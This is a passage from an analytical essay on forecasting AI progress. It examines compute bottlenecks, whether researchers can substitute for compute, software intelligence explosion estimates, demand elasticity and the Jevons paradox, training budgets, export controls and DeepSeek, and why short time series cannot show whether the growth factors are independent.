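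The fit covers about four orders of magnitude, but the line levels off somewhat at the top, and two families are a small sample. More importantly, the check doesn't test the idea-production equation. All the models in a family use the same algorithms, so comparing them can't show whether more experiments would have produced better ones. The historical trends can't show this either, because compute, staff and algorithmic efficiency all grew fairly steadily, and a constant rate of discovery unrelated to compute would fit them about as well.

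### The projected delays

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker projected future compute using OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that computation per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. On this path, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. They extended the 2029–2030 growth rate indefinitely.

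Their model then predicts that AI systems will first complete tasks that take a human a month, at 50 percent reliability, in 2033, four years later than the 2029 date given by extending the old trend. At 80 percent reliability the delay is seven years, because models reach any given task length later at the higher reliability and more of the progress has to happen after compute growth has slowed. One-week tasks at 50 percent reliability are delayed by only two years, because models reach them earlier and less of the progress has to happen after the slowdown.

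These delays could be longer. If the levelling off among the Llama and Qwen models is real, each further increase in the horizon takes more compute than the last. In a version of the model that allows for this, the delay in reaching one-week tasks is seven years instead of two.

More recent data suggest faster growth. The model's trend has the horizon doubling every seven months, but *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites METR for a doubling time of four to seven months, with the faster figures coming from models released since 2024. When Whitfill, Snodin and Becker published in November 2025, one-month tasks were three to four years away at seven months per doubling, but a four-month doubling time would put them about two years away, before the projected slowdown begins. An acceleration would also undermine the proof, which requires a constant growth rate. If the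 horizon began growing faster while compute growth stayed the same, either something other than compute must have contributed or the return to compute must have risen. Whitfill and colleagues note that their delays are upper bounds if the return to compute rose.

The compute projection is also more than a year old. Anyone who uses these dates should first replace it with OpenAI's current plans, since a larger build-out would postpone the slowdown and shorten the delays. The three researchers offer a web tool that converts any path of compute or spending into time horizons.

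### Can researchers replace compute?

In an appendix, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker add researchers to the model. They replace E with E^(1−α) × L^α, which combines experimental compute with the number of researchers, L, and assume that L keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then slows growth in the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50.

They set the researchers' exponent α to 0.67 and cite Ho and Whitfill, who use 0.67 as the exponent on compute. The apparent mix-up has little effect. If the compute exponent is 0.67 and compute grows at Ho and Whitfill's rate, the slowdown is about 47 percent, or 44 percent with their higher estimate of staff growth. In the example with slower spending, a compute exponent of 0.67 and staff growth of 1.6× a year would shorten the 14.2-year wait to about 12.8 years. This requires hiring to continue while spending on compute slows, which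 Whitfill, Snodin and Becker doubt would happen because the same investment pays for both.

This variant still assumes a particular degree of substitutability between researchers and compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to researchers, a lab that minimises its costs will use σ percent more compute per researcher. If σ is above 1, researchers and compute are substitutes, and adding researchers can speed up discovery without limit even if compute stays fixed. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and fixed compute caps the speed of discovery. The appendix uses the borderline case, σ = 1.

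Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, from wages, compute prices, headcounts and compute use at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the labs' compute per employee rose proportionally more than this relative price fell. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, which implies that compute and labor are strong substitutes.

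Informative experiments may have to grow with the largest models. In that case, the relevant input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet labs did not shift from experiments towards researchers. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ falls to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

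The data are too weak to decide between the two, with only 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute for every firm and year. This assumption holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. A different way of calculating compute prices also lowers the estimate of 2.58 to 0.89, just low enough to indicate complements, although Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively unchanged.

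Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They propose that labs randomly vary how much labour and compute each team gets, or at least ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### How fast could software improve on fixed hardware?

Estimates of σ from other industries mostly imply that inputs are complements. Tom Davidson collects estimates from about 0.45 to 0.87 in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Epoch AI used an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing to argue that software progress on fixed hardware would soon stall.

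If researchers and compute start with equal weight, unlimited researchers can raise the speed of progress by at most a factor of 2^(σ/(1−σ)). Davidson assumes equal weights throughout. Ho and Whitfill put compute's share of research spending at about two thirds, and using that as its weight lowers the ceiling considerably:

| σ | Ceiling with equal weights | Ceiling with compute at two thirds |
|---|---|---|
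| 0.50 | 2× | 1.5× |
| 0.71 | 6× | 2.8× |
| 0.83 | 32× | 7.6× |
| 0.87 | 100× | 15× |
| 1 or more | none | none |

Davidson thinks that a ceiling below 10× is implausible and one below 30× somewhat implausible, so he expects σ to lie between 0.83 and 1 for AI research. The industrial estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas automated research could multiply labour by many orders of magnitude. They also measure labour by the number of workers, without allowing for smarter or faster ones. Over longer periods, firms reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful, which raises σ, and fast AI researchers might reorganise their own research in weeks.

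Davidson's most direct reply to the compute objection is that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. This doesn't help if only experiments near the size of the largest runs are informative. But Davidson observes that algorithmic progress did not slow down over the past decade, even though the world could run fewer and fewer such experiments because the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute.

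That is a good argument against a σ of zero, though scale-dependent gains could have kept the measured rate steady while discovery slowed.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson make the wider case for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating pace without more hardware. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, better algorithms let a lab run more of them on the same chips. These extra AI researchers find further improvements, and progress accelerates if the improvements outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ones.

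Whitfill and Wu derive what this requires:

- If σ is above 1, λ/β has to exceed 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, λ/β times labour's share of research has to exceed 1.
- If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

If σ is below 1, the pace of algorithmic progress cannot accelerate forever, but it could still accelerate a lot. With a ceiling of 32×, years of progress could happen in months before the acceleration reached its limit. Davidson estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance of gaining at least five orders of magnitude of effective compute in under a year without more hardware.

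According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of λ/β for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which would be high enough for self-sustaining acceleration if σ is above 1. If σ is exactly 1 and labour has a one-third share, the effective values fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, and progress on fixed hardware slows down. The estimate for OpenAI, 0.95, is slightly too low for self-sustaining acceleration even without compute bottlenecks.

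### Evidence from 2026

Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed. They think the answer depends on whether experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Small experiments may be a poor guide to what works at that scale, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs and might learn to do so better.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) directly tested whether skill can substitute for compute in *TasteVal*. They gave AI models and human experts eight research problems, each with up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The participants only chose experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI model wrote the code, so differences in coding ability didn't affect the scores. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less compute than the best human attempt to reach the same score (95 percent interval 1.15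 to 4.37). By this measure, frontier models have doubled their advantage every three months since December 2025.

Choosing experiments well can therefore replace much of the compute, at least in small runs. It's less clear that this extends to frontier research. Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to give quick feedback on a single chip, where compute is least likely to be a bottleneck. The models' final scores relative to the experts also improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration, so matching an expert's result with less compute seems easier than getting far beyond it.

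Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already improves AI research enough to sustain an acceleration. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. In their calibration, a sustained acceleration requires each additional point to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speed-up from using AI, over a period when the company's models gained about 16 points. That is 9 percent per point, below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

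The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the 15 percent threshold is based on algorithms improving 3× a year. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of 10× a year for all software improvements together, which would lower the threshold to about 7 percent if research inputs grew at the same rate as before. They expect the productivity gain per point to keep rising, too.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli finds a self-sustaining acceleration on fixed compute in 49 percent of his simulations. His model includes the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute their experiments need. The figure is therefore an estimate of how likely an acceleration would be if experiments were not a bottleneck, and it is not evidence about whether they are.

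Discovery would still depend on spending if AI replaced human researchers, because AI researchers run on chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A lab whose budget stops growing has to divide the same chips between experiments and the AI systems that design them. Slower spending growth would therefore slow discovery even if σ is high, unless efficiency gains alone keep the number of AI researchers growing fast enough.

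If they can, the correlation between spending and algorithmic progress could largely disappear. The 5 OOM in Davidson's definition would close most of the example's gap within a year, regardless of budgets. A forecaster who takes this possibility seriously should simulate it as a separate scenario and use a positive correlation between spending and algorithmic growth in the others. Using a single correlation for every run would underweight worlds in which spending stalls and algorithms improve faster than ever.

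## Do efficiency gains raise spending, and what moves all three factors together?

Efficiency gains raise total spending on AI only if use grows by a larger factor than the price falls. Most estimates of how demand responds to price are close to this threshold, so the direct effect could be to raise or lower spending. Spending on the largest training run depends more on competition and on the revenue that developers and investors expect. A change in those expectations can speed up or slow down several factors together. A chip shortage, however, can slow hardware progress while giving developers more reason to improve algorithms.

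### The rebound effect

When an improvement makes something cheaper to use, people use more of it, which offsets part of the saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. If the extra use outweighs the saving, total consumption of the resource rises, which they call the Jevons paradox.

The size of the effect depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls 1 percent. If ε is constant, use is proportional to p^−ε. Spending is price times use, so

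spending ∝ p^(1−ε)

If the price of a capability halves, spending on it rises 41 percent when the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, stays the same when it is 1, and falls 29 percent when it is 0.5.

Better hardware and better algorithms both lower the price. If sellers pass on the savings, spending on AI use grows at

g_use = m + (ε − 1) × (g_H + g_A)

where m is the growth in demand that would happen at constant prices. Suppose that training budgets grow in step with spending on use. With the standard deviations of the earlier example, growth in spending and in algorithmic efficiency would then have a correlation of about 2 × (ε − 1), which is 0.2 at an elasticity of 1.1 and −0.2 at 0.9. A forecaster would need to know ε quite precisely to get even the sign right.

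### How demand responds to price

Cloud computing has the longest record. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) lists three studies of it, with elasticity estimates of 1.2 for Amazon's service in 2013, 0.63 to 0.94 for different groups of virtual machines, and about 0.5 in the third study.

Much of the public data on language models comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models and pay by the token (a word or part of a word). *State of AI* (2026) finds that models priced 10 percent lower get only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. The implied elasticity, below 0.1, is misleading because the expensive models are usually better.

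Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, avoided this problem by comparing companies that sell access to the same open-source model at different prices. They estimate a price elasticity of demand of 0.55 when they ignore differences between models and 1.08 when they allow for them. Their preferred estimate is 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22, so the true figure could easily be on either side of 1. This estimate probably overstates how much total demand responds to price, because it also counts customers who switch to a cheaper seller of the same model. They therefore think the Jevons paradox is unlikely in the short run, but they leave the long run open, since firms may need time to find uses for cheaper AI.

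OpenAI's discounts in the summer of 2026 show how data from a single product can mislead. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of the model GPT-5.6 Terra rose 5.6-fold during discounts of up to 60 percent, and use of the cheaper Luna 13.8-fold during discounts of up to 90 percent. At the full discounts, spending on the two models would have risen about 2.2-fold and 1.4-fold, which implies elasticities of 1.9 and 1.1. But about three quarters of the gain in market share came from other developers' models. Both models were also less than three weeks old when the discounts began, so use was probably rising anyway. Combined daily use was higher even after a temporary 50 percent discount ended and prices doubled, averaging 1.38 times its level during the discount.

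### Cheaper capabilities, costlier frontier models

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a fixed level of performance gets cheaper. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Their main estimates cover models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in the price of a given score | 90% interval |
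|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 5.3× | 2.4 to 11.5× |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7× | 5.3 to 25.9× |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 4.7× | 0.7 to 32× |

The software estimate uses only 13 data points and is consistent with no fall. Over the same period, the cost of running the top-scoring model of the day rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models became larger and generated much more text while reasoning. If the price per token falls to a tenth but the new best model needs 100 times as many tokens, running it costs 10 times as much.

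The rising cost of a benchmark run looks like a strong rebound, and developers may well be using efficiency gains to build more capable models instead of cheaper ones. But that cost doesn't measure how much customers spent, and most customers don't use the best model. Demirer and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 at least 90 percent of tokens on OpenRouter came from models clearly below the frontier. The average price per token stayed roughly constant during 2025, while the models customers chose kept improving.

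Prices can also fall because sellers accept smaller margins. To isolate algorithmic progress, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these, so competition should keep margins low. After dividing out hardware progress, they estimated that algorithmic efficiency improved about 3× a year.

This calculation estimates algorithmic progress as what remains after dividing out hardware progress, so errors in the two estimates are negatively correlated. Gundlach and colleagues divide by 1.43, which corresponds to a 30 percent yearly fall in hardware cost. But the title of the source they cite gives a 30 percent rise in performance per dollar, which corresponds to dividing by 1.3. Using 1.3 would raise the estimate of algorithmic progress on GPQA-Diamond from 3.2× to 3.5× a year.

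### From revenue to training budgets

Spending on AI can rise while the largest training run gets cheaper. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). New methods of training models to reason had let developers match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. In Epoch AI's illustration, the cost of a run falls from $202 million to $22 million.

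OpenAI could have used the new methods in a training run as large as GPT-4.5's, but this would have required more experiments and data, and it had little time because of competition. Its total R&D compute budget still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI expected the next flagship model to need more compute again.

Final training runs account for a small part of R&D compute spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the share at 9.6 percent for OpenAI, 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax.

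Over longer periods, training budgets should depend on how much more revenue a better model brings in. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) models this with a demand curve in which customers pay more per token for higher quality. In a simpler version, a model trained with effective compute C earns V(C) after the cost of serving customers, and the developer chooses spending S to maximise V(C) − S. Since C equals S × H × A, the answer depends on the shape of V:

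- If every tenfold increase in C adds the same amount of revenue, the best S doesn't depend on H or A at all.
- If revenue grows with the square root of C, doubling efficiency doubles the best S.
- If revenue stops growing once a model is good enough, further efficiency gains reduce the best S.

Competition makes the third case less likely, because what counts as "good enough" depends on what rivals offer. When an algorithmic improvement spreads to every developer, a company that uses it to cut its training budget falls behind those that use it to train better models.

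Anthropic's recent accounts show revenue and compute spending rising together, with revenue growing much faster. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Its spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion. Revenue grew 14-fold and this spending nearly 4-fold, so spending fell from twice revenue to 55 percent of revenue.

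Expected revenue probably matters more to training budgets than current revenue. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on compute for customers. Its revenue was $4.5 billion, so investors had to cover the shortfall. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, about 17 times its annualised revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Those commitments make sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly.

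In the short run, more customers can leave less compute for training, because serving customers and training models use the same chips. Epoch AI attributes $4 billion of OpenAI's $5.8 billion compute spending in 2024 to training and research. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, so competition for chips between training and customers has probably increased since then.

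Epoch AI says rapid growth in revenue and funding let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their compute faster than the rest of the world. That is plausible, but the causes are hard to separate because more compute produces better models, which earn more revenue, and the prospect of revenue attracts money for more compute. Efficiency gains help at every stage. Compute, revenue and funding would rise together whichever of these links was strongest.

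The accounts show that compute spending does not follow current revenue one for one. But we can't use them to measure how much an efficiency gain adds to a training budget, because nobody knows what developers would have spent without it.

### Causes that affect several factors

If two factors respond roughly in proportion to a shared cause, the correlation it creates between them is the product of their correlations with the cause. For example, if investor confidence has a correlation of 0.7 with spending growth and 0.3 with algorithmic growth, it creates a correlation of 0.21 between the two. The contributions of causes that are unrelated to each other add up, and some are negative.

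| Shared cause | Spending and algorithms | Spending and price-performance |
|---|---|---|
| Investor confidence | Positive | Negative at first, later positive |
| Recession or funding collapse | Positive | Negative at first, later positive |
| AI that speeds up research | Probably positive | Positive, after a delay |
| Regulation or training pauses | Depends on what they restrict | Weak if chip orders continue |
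| Export controls, for affected developers | Negative if economising outweighs lost experiments | Positive |

**Investor confidence.** In October 2026, doubts about debt-funded data centres led to a global selloff in AI and technology shares. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that some investors' valuation of Anthropic fell from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week. Lower valuations make raising money for training and research more expensive. They may also reduce chip orders, which would make chips cheaper at first but leave manufacturers with less to invest. The effects need not be immediate. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, and Meta was still trying to raise up to $95 billion during the selloff.

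**Recession or funding collapse.** A recession would reduce customer spending, and higher borrowing costs would affect chip factories, data centres and AI developers at the same time. A decade in which investors avoided AI would move the projected date much more than a short recession would.

A collapse could reduce the compute labs already have, as well as stop it from growing. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. If they could no longer pay the rent, they would lose compute they rely on for experiments, and their algorithmic progress would slow more than it would at a lab that owns its chips.

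AI systems could move all three factors together by improving chip design and algorithms while earning revenue to pay for more of both. The evidence so far is for software. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) credits the model GPT-5.6 Sol with rewriting low-level code, which helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20 percent, and with running experiments that made token generation more than 15 percent more efficient. These are OpenAI's own figures, people supervised the work, and the gains apply more to running a model than to training one.

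OpenAI announced price cuts of 80 percent for Luna and 20 percent for Terra at the same time, but the cuts don't measure the efficiency gain. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that cheaper Chinese models had also put pressure on OpenAI.

A better chip design would take longer to have an effect, because manufacturers have to produce the chip before anyone can buy it. The link between algorithmic progress and spending could become strong sooner. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI. If that fails, algorithmic progress will disappoint and investors will probably provide less money.

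**Regulation and training pauses.** A cap on the size of training runs would reduce spending on the largest run but still allow smaller experiments, and it would give developers a stronger reason to improve their algorithms. Spending and algorithmic progress could then move in opposite directions. A pause that also covers experiments would slow both. Developers who keep their chips during a short pause can use them to serve customers, then make up some of the lost training afterward.

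Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in 2026, but Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the company won't slow down alone. Forecasts of what the best-funded developer can afford depend on whether a pause is coordinated, because if only one company pauses, another may take its place, whereas a coordinated pause would hold back all the candidates.

### Scarcity and DeepSeek

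Developers who can't get enough chips have more reason to economise on computation, so scarcity could make hardware and algorithmic progress negatively correlated. China is the most discussed example. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip Nvidia designed for China to comply with the 2022 rules.

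The H800 matches the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 but moves data between chips more slowly. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes how DeepSeek changed the way it divided work among chips to compensate. This fits the idea that scarcity influenced the direction of DeepSeek's research.

Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours, according to Sanderson and colleagues. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse, took 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours. At $1.50 to $3 an hour, the range that Denain and Wu assume for Chinese developers, V3 cost about $4 million to $8 million. At the same prices, Llama would have cost $46 million to $93 million.

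*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion. It describes a training run of more than $100 million compressed to less than $6 million, and calls export controls a selection pressure that forced the innovations. There are good reasons to doubt this account:

- The low figure covers one training run. If final runs took the same share of research and development compute at DeepSeek as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, a $5.6 million run would imply $25 million to $58 million in total.
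- Some critics doubt DeepSeek's figures, as Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge.
- Chinese developers had other sources of chips. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) reports that major Chinese firms were still obtaining restricted ones, and the controls do not stop them from renting computation in other countries.
- DeepSeek might have made many of the same choices without a shortage. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, a design that researchers were using well before the controls.

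*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* also cites a RAND report that puts the operating costs of Chinese models at a sixth to a tenth of those of comparable American systems, and attributes the gap to hardware constraints. If the comparison is based on prices rather than operating costs, thin margins could explain much of the gap. Demirer and colleagues found that open-source models in general cost about 90 percent less than closed models of the same measured intelligence.

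Other evidence suggests that scarcity did affect research. DeepSeek's chief executive said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which those affected by export controls spent more on research and filed more patents. But more research spending at chip companies does not necessarily speed up progress in AI algorithms.

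Scarcity also leaves developers with less compute for experiments. A capable team can still make large efficiency gains, as DeepSeek did, but its example doesn't show whether more chips would have led to larger gains.

The effect on a forecast depends on which developers face the shortage. Export controls limit Chinese developers' hardware, but DeepSeek publishes its methods and models, so American developers can use its algorithms on their own larger supply of chips. Scarcity in China then raises the efficiency available to the best-funded developer without reducing that developer's spending or price-performance. A forecast should include a negative correlation only if the best-funded developer also faces a shortage, for example of memory or electricity.

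## Can past data show whether the factors are independent?

Past data cannot show whether the three factors are independent. All three have followed steady trends, so their levels correlate whether or not they are linked. Yearly growth rates are a better guide, but 15 years of data are too few to detect a moderate correlation, and nobody has a reliable yearly series for algorithmic efficiency. Errors in the data can also create false correlations. Experiments can test some of the links much more precisely.

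### Why rising series correlate

Statisticians have known about this problem for a century. Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, compared the Church of England's share of marriages with the death rate from 1866 to 1911. Both fell, and their correlation was 0.95. The odds against getting such a result by chance were many millions to one under the usual significance test, yet Yule thought the correlation was sheer nonsense.

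The test assumes that each year's data are unrelated to the previous year's. Both series drifted downwards for decades, so 46 years of data contained far fewer than 46 independent observations. Yule illustrated this with two identical waves, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Their correlation over a full cycle is zero, but a short stretch of each wave is almost a straight line, so a sample from a small part of the cycle nearly always gives a correlation close to +1 or −1. The boom in AI compute since 2010 could be a short stretch of this kind.

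Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, measured how often the usual test finds a relationship between unrelated series. They simulated pairs of independent random walks, in which each value is the previous value plus a random amount. Each series had 50 periods. The test should have reported a false relationship 5 percent of the time, but it did so in 76 percent of trials. When they compared period-to-period changes instead of levels, the rate fell to 8 percent. They also cite a study of British consumer spending from 1947 to 1962, a record about as long as the one for AI. Two economic variables explained 99 percent of the variation in the level of spending but none of the variation in its yearly changes.

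A longer record might not help. Johansen (2007) notes in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series* that the measured correlation between some independent series of this kind doesn't seem to settle on any value as data accumulate. Distance correlation, which can also detect curved relationships, has the same weakness. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) describes simulations in which unrelated random walks of 500 steps still had substantial distance correlations.

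### What to compare instead

The simplest remedy is to compare growth rates, checking whether algorithms improved unusually fast in the years when spending grew unusually fast. *Asymptotics of Yule's nonsense correlation for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck paths* (2025) explains that the measured correlation approaches the true one as data accumulate, if growth rates fluctuate around stable averages and shocks to them fade quickly.

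Granger and Newbold recommend this approach but warn that it doesn't always work. When they added temporary noise to their random walks, tests on the changes found false relationships about twice as often as they should have. Measurement error is this kind of noise, and estimates of AI spending and efficiency contain a lot of it.

An analyst can also fit a straight line to the logarithm of each factor and compare the factors' deviations from their lines. This works only if the factors return to their trends fairly quickly. According to a formula from Granger and Newbold, if 90 percent of each deviation persists into the next period, two unrelated series with 20 observations will on average appear to explain 47 percent of each other's variation.

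The most important question for a long forecast is whether the factors' average growth rates over a decade or more tend to be high or low together. Neither method measures this. The whole history of deep learning provides roughly one such average for each factor.

Cointegration comes closer to testing a long-run link. Two drifting series are cointegrated if some combination of them keeps returning to the same level. The idea-production equation, in which experimental compute E drives algorithmic efficiency A, implies a relationship of this kind. In logarithms it becomes

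log g_A = constant + λ log E − β log A

If the growth rate g_A stays within a stable range, then the difference λ log E − β log A must too, even though E and A both keep rising. If algorithms improve at their own pace regardless of experiments, nothing keeps that difference within a stable range. It would be evidence against independence if algorithmic progress repeatedly sped up after surges in research compute and slowed after slumps, until the difference returned to its earlier range, but research compute has had hardly any slumps so far.

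### How little 15 years can show

Suppose that someone had accurate growth rates for two factors over 15 years and found a correlation of 0.3. A standard way to calculate the margin of error is to convert the correlation r into

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n observations. Here z is 0.31 and its standard error is 0.29. Converting the ends of the range back gives a 95 percent interval of about −0.25 to 0.70 for the correlation, which includes a modest negative link, no link and a strong positive one.

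The next table shows how likely a standard test at the 5 percent level is to detect a real correlation. The examples come from the mechanisms described in earlier sections.

| True correlation | Example | Chance of detection with 15 years | Years needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Spending and algorithms, if gains grow with scale as the Transformer's did | 11% | 194 |
| 0.3 | Spending and price-performance, middle wartime learning rate | 19% | 85 |
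| 0.46 | Spending and algorithms, if discovery depends only on research compute | 41% | 35 |
| 0.7 | Spending and price-performance, highest wartime learning rate | 85% | 14 |

Detecting a correlation of 0.3 would take 85 years of data, so a record starting in 2010 would be long enough in about 2095. The examples also make the test look more sensitive than it is, because they describe lasting growth rates. Yearly changes might correlate less if spending takes several years to affect the other factors.

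A statistically significant result would mislead in a different way. With 15 observations, only a measured correlation above about 0.51 is significant. If the true correlation is 0.3, every significant positive result overstates it by at least 70 percent.

Real data would probably be less informative than this, because a fast year tends to precede another fast year. If half of each year's deviation carries over to the next in both series, then by Granger and Newbold's formula, 15 years of data are only about as informative as 9 independent years. The interval around 0.3 then widens to about −0.45 to 0.80. Testing several possible delays between cause and effect also raises the risk of a false positive. Testing three pairs of factors at four delays takes 12 tests, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 46 percent.

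### No yearly record of algorithmic progress

These calculations assume that yearly growth rates exist for each factor, but none exist for algorithmic efficiency because of how researchers usually estimate it.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* uses about 231 models that researchers had tested on three standard text collections. For each model it records the loss, the publication date, the number of parameters N and the size of the training dataset D. It starts from the scaling law

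loss = a/N^ν + b/D^δ

where ν and δ determine how quickly larger models and datasets reduce the loss. It then multiplies N and D by efficiency factors that grow at a constant exponential rate with the publication date. A model from a later year thus counts as if it had more parameters and more data than it really did. The researchers compared about 90 versions of this formula by how well they predicted models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

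A constant rate cannot correlate with anything, so this estimate can't test independence. The researchers checked whether progress sped up after any of several cutoff years between 2016 and 2020, and only the 2017 cutoff showed a pronounced difference. They acknowledge that their data are too limited to rule out smaller changes and that their method can't reliably measure progress over short periods.

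The researchers note that even the average rate of algorithmic progress is hard to separate from growth in compute, because new algorithms and larger training runs arrived together. Their data also cannot rule out Gundlach and colleagues' view that most of the measured progress came from gains that depend on scale, because versions of the formula whose exponents change over time predicted the left-out models almost as well as the preferred version did.

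### Correlations created by the measurements

Two estimates that share an input can correlate even if the things they measure do not. Yule's textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, shows this for two ratios with the same denominator. If three unrelated quantities have the same percentage spread, dividing each of the first two by the third gives ratios with a correlation of about 0.5.

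Estimates of AI spending and estimates of price-performance often use the same hardware prices. Developers rarely publish the cost of a training run, so *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) modelled it from hardware, energy, cloud rental and staff costs. The paper found that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4× a year since 2016. If an analyst converts a run's computation into dollars using a hardware price that is 10 percent too high, estimated spending will be too high. Price-performance estimated from the same price will be too low, so the shared error creates a negative correlation between the two estimates.

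Suppose that the true yearly changes in spending and price-performance are independent, with standard deviations of s and h, and that the shared price error adds changes with a standard deviation of e. The measured correlation is then

−e² / √((s² + e²)(h² + e²))

With the earlier example's values of 0.10 and 0.04 OOM for s and h, and a price error of 0.04 OOM (about 10 percent), the artificial correlation is −0.26, which is about as large as the real correlations a forecaster hopes to find.

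Its sign depends on which quantity the analyst calculates from the others:

| Calculation | Error | Artificial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Spending from FLOP and hardware prices | Price too high | Negative between spending and price-performance |
| FLOP from spending and hardware prices | Price too high | Positive between physical compute and price-performance |
| Spending and algorithmic efficiency both from FLOP | FLOP too high | Negative between spending and algorithmic efficiency |

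The last row affects spending and algorithmic efficiency, the pair that matters most for the projected date. If someone overestimates the FLOP in a training run, the run looks more expensive than it was. Its algorithms also look less efficient, because the model seems to have needed more computation to reach its performance.

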